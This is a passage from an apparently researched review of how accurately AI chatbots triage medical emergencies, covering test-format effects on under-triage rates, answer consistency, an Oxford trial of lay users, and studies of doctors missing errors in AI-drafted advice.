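This time the free-text answers scored worse. The models under-triaged the emergencies 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they answered a patient-style message in prose, nearly the same rate that had caused the alarm.

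But the low-scoring answers typically advised same-day care, and none told the patient to wait two days. For DKA without laboratory results, the typical reply said that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check. For asthma, the typical advice was to be seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency room. The scale has no letter for "today", so a same-day answer has to be scored as either C, which allows up to 48 hours, or D. The judging models, which had instructions to score the main recommendation and disregard the conditions, chose C. When the six models had to pick a letter themselves for the same DKA message, they chose D in all 12 runs.

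Together, the two studies show that the test format can change the measured rate a lot in either direction, and that nobody can tell which way beforehand. Someone who read only the first could dismiss the 52% as an artefact and assume that chatbots are safer in ordinary conversation, while someone who read only the second could conclude that the exam format makes them look better than they are. Because the researchers collected separate answers in each format, the models' advice may have differed, as well as how it was scored.

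Doctors disagree about whether "today, or the emergency room if" is good enough advice. The emergency doctor who audited a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and thought same-day care was appropriate for the symptom-only cases. But this was one doctor's view of a small sample, and three doctors had labelled the same cases D. Someone with type 1 diabetes will usually have a glucose meter, so the condition is fair. But the advice also leaves the last step to a person who feels ill, perhaps at eleven at night when every clinic is closed, and who could easily end up waiting until morning.

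Part of the original finding still holds. When the message included the raised carbon dioxide, the six models chose the emergency room (D) in 12 of 12 runs in the original format, whereas ChatGPT Health had chosen the less urgent C in 13 of 16. According to the supplement, the product was running on a small model, GPT-5 mini, at the time, so its failure was probably at least partly a weakness of that model. Without the measurements, nearly every model advised something less urgent than the emergency room in every format. However, the expected answer of D was carried over from the fuller version of the vignette, and it may not be the only defensible answer when the measurements are missing.

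### Why four vignettes can't carry a rate

Even in a perfect format, these cases could not show how often ChatGPT Health under-triages emergencies in general. The 64 responses are 16 near-copies of each of four vignettes, and the vignettes cover only two conditions. Answers to near-copies tend to agree, so each additional one tells us little. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of responses by

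1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of responses per vignette and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The four counts (13, 15, 5 and 0 out of 16) give a ρ of about 0.62. The divisor is then 1 + 15 × 0.62, or 10.3, and the 64 responses carry about as much information as six independent ones. Three failures in six would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

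The choice of conditions affects the rate even more. Adding the four textbook emergencies lowers it from 52% to 17% (33 of 192), and then leaving out asthma would lower it to 3%. None of these is the rate in real use, because the cases were not a sample of the emergencies that users bring to the tool.

Changing the vignette can reverse the ranking of the models. On Fraile Navarro and colleagues' own asthma case, with letters, GPT-5.2 mostly failed and Claude Opus 4.6 always passed. On the original symptom-only asthma case, also with letters, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in all 16 variants and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 7.

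The 33 responses show only that, in January 2026, a health tool open to the public repeatedly told a man with signs that his breathing was failing during an asthma attack that he could wait a day or two. That is reason enough to fix the tool, whatever its overall error rate.

### What the reviewers said, and what OpenAI said

The journal's peer reviewers had raised most of these objections before publication. One said that the prompts did not resemble what a real patient might write, and suggested letting the model give open-ended answers and sorting them afterwards. The reviewer was also concerned that the main claim rested on four emergency vignettes, and wrote after the revision that "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its output. Another reviewer doubted that people in a true emergency would consult a chatbot instead of calling an ambulance.

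In reply, the team added the textbook emergencies and five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. It kept the letters because they make the scoring reproducible, acknowledged the limitation in the paper, and confirmed that it had tried no other wording of the prompt.

The researchers also argued that tidy vignettes make the test easier, so that real conversations would probably go no better. There is some support for this. ChatGPT Health chose correctly in 78% of the single-letter responses with findings and 55% of those without, and most users have no laboratory results. In the emergencies, though, it did slightly better without the findings, under-triaging 15 of 32 responses compared with 18 of 32. A real conversation also lets the tool ask for what is missing. (How real users fare with a chatbot is the subject of the next section.)

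OpenAI's objection is similar to the reviewers'. A spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that the test's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and Medical Brief reports that OpenAI also said it keeps updating the model. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, which is a weak defence because the tool's purposes include advising on urgency. Ruani, whose criticism of general chatbots appears in the first section, told Medical Brief that "a plausible risk of harm is enough to justify stronger safeguards".

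Fraile Navarro and colleagues' second study supports the point about conversation. About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. A test that stops after one message therefore scores an opening reply as if it were final advice. The researchers propose scripting the patient's answers so that every model receives the same facts in reply to its questions. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

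Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category instead of writing a reply, so no judge has to interpret their answers. The best model triaged 72.1% of synthetic cases correctly, too few to replace existing triage software. The models were more promising as an early filter. With an error margin of 5%, the best one could determine whether a case was an emergency for about half of users after a few initial questions, and the rest would continue with the full assessment.

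### Tests from the second half of 2026

Two later studies let chatbots answer in their own words and had specialists score the replies. In July 2026, the respiratory benchmark described in the first section put 150 questions to three general chatbots. In August, Cai and colleagues sent 50 urological vignettes in Chinese to six models, three times each. The last column counts responses to cases that needed emergency care.

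| Test | Model | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Respiratory | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Respiratory | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Urological | Ant Afu | 2.7% | 0 of 75 |
| Urological | Qwen 3.8-MAX | 3.3% | 0 of 75 |
| Urological | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0% | 0 of 75 |
| Urological | DeepSeek V4 | 4.7% | 0 of 75 |
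| Urological | Kimi 3.0 | 6.0% | 1 of 75 (1%) |
| Urological | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 5 of 75 (7%) |

The respiratory study avoids the problem of the missing letter because its five-level scale separates same-day care from care within 24 to 72 hours. ChatGPT-5.5 missed four emergencies, advising same-day care in three and less urgent care in one. Grok 4.1 missed 11 and advised less urgent care than same-day in five. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* also took two thirds of its questions from enquiries that patients had posted publicly, so they are probably closer to real messages than the Mount Sinai vignettes are. The instruction to answer in "clear and concise language" may have led the models to omit some warnings.

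In the urological test, the models under-triaged mostly by recommending home observation for cases that needed a clinic visit. The ranking deserves little weight because no two models differed significantly in accuracy after Cai and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 came last, although it had been the least likely to answer confidently when Afrasyab cut off half of the user's message. Noticing missing information and acting on the information given therefore seem to be different skills.

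An answer can get the urgency right and still include unsafe advice. In a case where a trapped foreskin was cutting off the blood supply, Kimi and DeepSeek told the patient to go to an emergency room but also gave detailed instructions for fixing the problem by hand. Both urologists judged the instructions unsafe because repeated attempts could delay treatment. They found dangerous errors in 3.1% of all 900 answers.

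Rates are higher in mental health. In the late-life depression benchmark, ChatGPT under-triaged 10.0% of cases, Gemini 15.6% and Doubao 22.2%.

These figures are far below 52%, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health has improved, because both the cases and the products were different. All the named versions have since had successors. The results suggest that good general chatbots in mid-2026 missed between none and a fifth of emergencies when given a complete written description, depending on the model and the specialty.

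### Wrong in the same way every time

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) shows that it may help little for users to repeat a question when they doubt the answer, or for developers to make a model's answers more consistent by reducing their randomness. The audit gave Japanese symptom descriptions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had it choose one of ten actions, from resting to calling an ambulance. Six of the scenarios were urgent, including a sudden severe headache, swollen lips with throat discomfort, and bleeding that was hard to stop.

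Harada ran these at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. At the high setting, the model gave its most common answer to a case in about 45% of runs, compared with 91% to 93% at the lowest. Lowering the temperature made the answers more consistent, but under-triage stayed between 99.7% and 100%. The model usually advised self-care for the headache, the swelling and the bleeding.

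The near-total failure is weak evidence about current chatbots. Harada used an old, small model and told it to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, so it may have been imitating what an ordinary person would do. The model also often marked the action as immediate, or named a more urgent step to take if things got worse, but neither counted towards the main score. These limitations don't affect the distinction between consistency and correctness.

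Newer models are fairly consistent even at their ordinary settings. In the respiratory study, ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically equivalent answers to 94.0% of questions when asked twice, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 89.3% and Grok 4.1 to 84.7%. This measure counts two equally dangerous answers as consistent. In the urological test, the share of vignettes given the same level of care in all three runs ranged from 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for Ant Afu.

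Users are more likely to notice a problem when a model's answers are inconsistent. Claude's five missed emergencies came from three vignettes, which it answered correctly in the other four runs, so asking again might well have exposed the error. ChatGPT Health gave wrong answers about the asthma attack with raised carbon dioxide 13 times out of 16. At that rate, a user who asked twice would get the same wrong advice both times in about two cases out of three. In most of the other cases, the user would get one right answer and one wrong one, with nobody to tell them which to follow.

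## Members of the public as the only check: the Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run from the University of Oxford, that measured what people typed to a chatbot and what they decided after reading its answers. The tests of ChatGPT Health and its rivals couldn't measure either, because researchers wrote or selected the messages and scored the replies. In the trial, 1,298 UK adults read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and where to go for help. People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who looked for help however they liked, and they were worse at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms.

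### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, with conditions ranging from a cold and hay fever to a blood clot in the lung and a bleed around the brain. They included irrelevant details alongside the symptoms and revised each scenario until they all agreed which of five options was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they thought relevant, and the researchers merged the lists.

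Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three models: GPT-4o, Meta's open model Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a site they trusted, such as the NHS website. Each group produced 600 responses.

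The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions directly. The first two columns of figures show how the models did on their own, and the last shows how often they mentioned a relevant condition while chatting with a participant.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Right disposition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in chats |
|---|---|---|---|
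| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right disposition. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate in the mid-forties, and was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions. All four groups chose the right disposition about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and tended to underestimate the urgency.

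The drop in correct dispositions, from 56.3% for the models alone to under 44.2% for their users, matters more for safety than the larger drop in correctly identified conditions, from 94.9% to under 34.5%. Someone with a brain bleed who goes to A&E can get a scan even if they can't name the condition. The larger drop is probably also a little inflated, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a long list had a better chance of a match.

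In a summary on the team's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with a language model. The trial supports this for naming a condition, but it found no difference in deciding where to go for care. A trial of this size could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

### Where the right answer got lost

The participants had read the whole scenario, so they had every fact the model needed, but many didn't pass them all on. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which left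 the model little room to suggest anything else.

People may write less carefully when they think a machine will read their message. Moritz Reis and colleagues at the University of Würzburg asked 500 people to write symptom reports about an unusual headache or a flu-like illness, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. Those written for the chatbot were of lower quality, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. Bartsch, writing for the university, says the team recommends showing users examples of good descriptions and programming the chatbot to ask for missing details.

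The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones when the user provided more detail. In two others, it focused its response on a single term that wasn't central to the case ("Saudi Arabia" in one of them). In another conversation, the model advised calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line, although all the participants lived in the UK.

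Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of all conversations. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers contained one. If k is the chance that a user keeps a relevant condition once the model has mentioned it, then

0.69 × k < 0.345

so k is at most about a half, and lower still if some users thought of the right condition without the model's help. More than half of the total loss therefore came after the model had already given a usable answer.

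Users had difficulty because the models mixed correct suggestions with incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the users' judgment improved the selection very little.

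Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions on its own and highest in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, a buyer would have learned little from a model's solo score about how its users would do.

### Two messages about a brain bleed

Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages and received opposite advice. One wrote that they had suddenly developed "the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and trouble tolerating light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, reports that GPT-4o told this participant to go to the emergency room because this could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage. The other participant described a "terrible" headache, according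 to The Global Filipino Magazine's *People using AI for symptom checks often get the diagnosis wrong*. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room, fluids and a painkiller.

Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences". That explanation is plausible here because "worst headache ever" is close to the phrase that medical textbooks use for this kind of bleed, and that phrase will appear many times in the text of a model trained on medical writing. A patient has no way of knowing that the phrase matters so much. But chatbots' answers also vary at random, so one pair of conversations can't show whether the wording or chance caused the difference. Sending each message 50 times would show whether the wording had an effect.

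The reply that suggested a migraine did say to see a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. That advice is dangerous for someone with a burst blood vessel in the head, because a person following it would lie in a dark room instead of calling an ambulance.

### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

To check whether doing well on medical exams means a model will help the public, the researchers gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions from MedQA, a standard question set, all about the conditions in the scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. In several combinations, the model got over 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

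An exam question supplies the relevant findings, already selected and worded by a doctor, along with a short list of possible answers. It therefore tests the step the models were already good at, but not how users decide what to mention or how they act on the reply.

Simulated patients did not match the real participants, even though they also held a conversation with the model. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 chats and told it to use lay language and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed with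 each other.

The simulations also didn't show which scenarios would cause trouble for real users. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on dispositions, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming conditions there was no relationship between the two. One explanation, from a comment in BMJ Future Health (2026), is that real patients don't put all their symptoms in the opening sentence, and they add distracting details because they don't know what matters. A language model playing a patient presumably has that medical knowledge, regardless of its instructions.

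This weakens some of the evidence on clarifying questions. The tests of Abbasian and colleagues' question-choosing tool and of Seo and colleagues' interviews both used simulated patients, so the gains could be much smaller with real ones.

### How well lay users check an answer

A patient at home reads every reply, so the unknown is d, the chance that they notice a harmful one. In the Oxford trial, two participants seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms and later used them to test whether the model's suggestions were right. This does check the model, but it also leaves out facts the model may need. In some conversations, users steered the model away from a mistake and reached a good answer.

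Other studies suggest that such users are a minority. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know who had written a reply rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were as willing to act on them. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and Bickmore surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what they read. But just 30 had followed the advice, a lower share than for search engines or health websites, so many may have been curious or unconvinced.

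Users' satisfaction is no guide to accuracy either. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. In a survey by West Health and Gallup, 11% of recent users said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. The survey can't show how many of them were right, or how many others received unsafe advice without recognizing it.

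### The case against the trial

The trial's results may be out of date, because all three models date from 2024 and their successors are far stronger. This matters most for dispositions (where the user should seek care). The models alone got only 56.3% of those right, so even a user who followed their advice perfectly would often have gone to the wrong place. Current models should give users better advice to follow.

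This argument is weaker for naming conditions. The old models already scored close to the maximum on that task when they had the full text, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. A newer model would have to improve the conversation by asking for what the user left out and making the most important suggestion stand out, and it may well do both. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users will benefit.

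The participants were also acting. They received £2.25 for the task, had nothing at stake, and could answer a follow-up question only from the text they had read, whereas someone with a real headache can say whether it hurts to bend their neck. A real patient might take more care, but might also be frightened or confused, and would have no written summary of their symptoms to copy from. Nobody knows which effect is larger. But the control group was acting too, so acting alone doesn't explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions.

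The scenarios covered common conditions that people may recognise or can easily look up. A chatbot might be more useful for a rare disease, where a search engine returns little that a layperson can use, but the trial didn't test this.

### Newer trials and real patients

No published study appears to have repeated the trial with models from 2025 or 2026. One of the researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain in triage. The newer tests in the previous section found errors, but no member of the public typed the messages or acted on the replies, so they can't show whether the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do when using it has narrowed.

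Tests of this kind are still the norm. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found 14 studies of chatbots meant to support communication with patients, and 11 of them assessed only the text the chatbots produced. Some trials with real patients measure other outcomes. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication.

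The trial closest to a repeat of the Oxford one is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to the listing on Veeva, a trial-search site, it compares laypeople who use the model DeepSeek with laypeople who use a search engine, with DeepSeek alone, and with doctors. No results seem to be public yet. The trial has about five times as many participants as the Oxford trial, so it should be able to detect smaller benefits.

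The best evidence from people with symptoms of their own comes from Google. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) invited Fitbit users in the US to describe their symptoms to a research chatbot built on Gemini, and 13,917 people completed a conversation between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The first let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four gathered more information over several turns. Those four were on average 27.6% more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a clinician.

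How the chatbot chose its questions made little difference. Versions that followed the standard questions doctors learn for taking a history were accurate 77.5% of the time, and versions that made up their own were accurate 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain from asking questions at all fits what doctors have long known. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an old outpatient study in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients.

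These figures of 72% to 78% measure how often the chatbot's list was right, so they are comparable to the 66% to 73% of Oxford conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, not to the Oxford users' own 34.5%. The improvement therefore looks modest, although the two studies scored answers too differently for an exact comparison. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford losses mainly to incomplete information from users, which an interview can fix. But the larger loss came after the model had replied, when users had to choose among its suggestions, and a list of five gives them more to choose from.

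The accuracy figures are also based on the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, fewer than one in ten of those who completed a conversation. This group would not include anyone whom the chatbot wrongly reassured and who never saw a doctor.

Models may also be less reliable in longer conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, on real exchanges from a Reddit forum where doctors answer patients. The models answered a patient's third question wrongly about three times as often as the first. Later questions may be harder, but one wrong answer also made another in the same conversation between 1.9 and 6.1 times as likely, so a user who keeps asking after a bad reply may be misled further.

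In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,470 adults in Portugal who used Ada Health's symptom checker through a private hospital network's app, and followed what they did after receiving its advice. These patients had to turn advice into a decision, as chatbot users do, although the tool is not a general chatbot. A panel of doctors judged its advice on urgency right in 77.0% of the cases they could assess. Among patients with complete records, the share who planned to go to the right kind of care rose only from 30.0% before using the tool to 35.3% afterwards. Many of the wrong plans were probably harmless, since over half of all patients intended to see a specialist when a GP would often have been enough.

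Patients' actions were much better than their stated plans, and 64.4% ended up in the right place. After stating their plans, they could press a "What's next?" button that led to services such as a remote consultation. The button may have helped more than the written advice by making the right choice easy. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the button's effect from the effects of patients changing their minds or of which appointments were available.

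The researchers also looked for harm among patients who had planned to go to an emergency department but then chose less urgent care. Doctors could judge 29 of these cases and thought that 27 of the patients had been right to stay away. They could not assess the 50 patients known to have managed their symptoms at home, because these patients had no clinical notes, and the researchers never learned what happened to another 749. Patients whom the tool had wrongly told to wait would most likely be in one of those two groups.

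## Doctors shown planted errors

A doctor who reads an AI's answer before the patient does should catch mistakes that a layperson can't. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving clinicians AI output with planted errors and counting how many the clinicians correct. In these studies every error reaches a reviewer, so r in the formula from the first section is 1, and the share corrected measures d × c, the chance that the reviewer notices an error and corrects it.

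### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

Many US patients message their doctors through an online patient portal, and some health systems use LLMs to draft the replies, which a clinician edits and sends. Biro and colleagues tested the clinician's review in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

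On average, doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the bad drafts. Each of the four bad drafts got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the bad drafts unedited. These figures imply that doctors edited roughly a quarter of the bad drafts but left the error in. A hospital that judges reviewers by how much they edit would count those as careful reviews.

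In the formula, d × c is therefore about one third. If 4% of drafts were harmful, 2.7% of all drafts would still be harmful after review at this rate. The invented values in the first section gave an optimistic 1.84%.

The true rate in a clinic could be higher or lower. The simulation had only four bad drafts, so the result depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Doctors might take more care with real patients, and a doctor who knows the patient might spot a wrong medicine at once. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were bad, and reviewers tend to catch fewer errors when errors are rare.

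Among the doctors, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. So a hospital that surveyed its staff instead of planting errors would probably have concluded that the review was working.

### Trained doctors with wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, let doctors choose whether to look at the AI's advice, whereas a drafted reply appears whether or not the doctor wants it. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations, and the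 other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group had written them. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with flawed advice, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

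These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the flawed group's cases came with sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those three cases as the other group did, their first choice was right only about 62% of the time on the three cases with wrong advice, a drop of 29 points. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

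No group worked without AI, however, so the trial can't show that doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the drop may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The trial also can't show how much the training helped, because everyone had it, but 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from the AI's errors.

The clearest evidence on whether experience helps doctors catch AI errors comes from a study of an older kind of AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but the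 accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

### Errors the model makes by itself

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes naturally. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their tool, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and shows the passages it relied on. The study ran CORA on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could install on its own computers.

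Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first gave their own answer, then saw CORA's answer and its passages. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. 37 of them improved and only one got worse, so on average the tool clearly helped, although some of the gain may have come simply from thinking again. Because the study recorded the doctors' first answers, its counts also show what happened when a doctor and the model disagreed:

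| CORA's answer | Doctor's first answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctors reached the right answer in 31 of them (34%). Biro's doctors fixed almost exactly the same share of bad drafts. The match is partly luck, given how different the tasks were, but both experiments suggest that a doctor stops about a third of an AI's errors.

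In 44 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the doctor's own first answer was wrong too, and none of these doctors found the right answer afterwards. Even if the doctors had never deferred to the model, they would have caught only 48 of its 92 errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers fail on different cases. The dermatologists' first answers were wrong in 48% of the decisions where CORA was wrong and 27% of those where it was right, so doctor and model tended to fail on the same questions.

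The other losses came from doctors who gave up their own right answer, which happened in 17 of 48 decisions. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues think that such passages may be more dangerous than none because they make the answer look verifiable.

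The sample was only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control which passages looked convincing. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who was already wavering may have rated them more generously. An experiment that randomly attached good, irrelevant and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers would settle the question.

### Why doctors miss the errors

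One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view became noticeably more likely to defer to it. Explanations from an LLM had a particularly strong effect when they came first. A drafted reply always comes first, so the doctor may only check whether it is good enough instead of working out what the patient needs.

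Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's would therefore probably help, but it would take up much of the time the draft was supposed to save. It also wouldn't solve the problem completely, because CORA's users all answered first and still abandoned 17 right answers.

Doctors may also mistake fluent text for correct text. This is hard to prove from these experiments, since none of them presented the same error in both good and bad prose. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM-written explanations made doctors agree more with the suggested diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. It also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and showing a visual explanation of each recommendation did not eliminate the effect.

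*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 real patient messages at Stanford, where clinicians had used the AI's draft for only 132. A checking model found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. The clinicians were good at avoiding drafts that answered only part of the question, greeted the patient by the wrong name or lacked empathy. But drafts that failed to escalate a case, or that left out advice on when to seek further help, were slightly more common among the ones they used. One would expect this if clinicians judge drafts mainly by how well they read. However, these increases were at most about one percentage point, and a fallible model labelled the errors, so the pattern may not be real.

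These experiments give little support to the idea that doctors miss errors because of time pressure. Qazi's doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far longer than anyone spends on a portal message, and bad advice still misled them. The dermatologists' session of 16 questions was estimated to take 20 to 30 minutes. Neither study compared different amounts of time, so they can't show how much worse a rushed reviewer would do. Careful review also takes time, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on a study that drew on 146,000 portal conversations, reports that errors in drafts can take up doctors' time.

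Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors in Biro's study caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and false statements. This doesn't support the natural expectation that omissions are harder to spot because there is nothing on the page to notice. But the study had only four bad drafts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference for doctors, and there are hints of one in the Stanford drafts. The difference is large for software that checks drafts.

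### Hiding who wrote the answer

If knowing that an answer comes from an AI makes doctors too trusting or too suspicious, hiding the source should change their judgment. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit and colleagues (2026) asked five hospital doctors in Israel to rate answers to questions about their own difficult cases. In the first stage, each doctor put five questions to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians, and rated the answers knowing which model had written them. In the second stage, each doctor submitted five new questions and received four answers in a uniform format, three from the same models and one from a human researcher who had searched the literature by hand.

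The median rating for the models' answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages. In the second stage, doctors rated the human's answers somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but the overall scores did not differ significantly.

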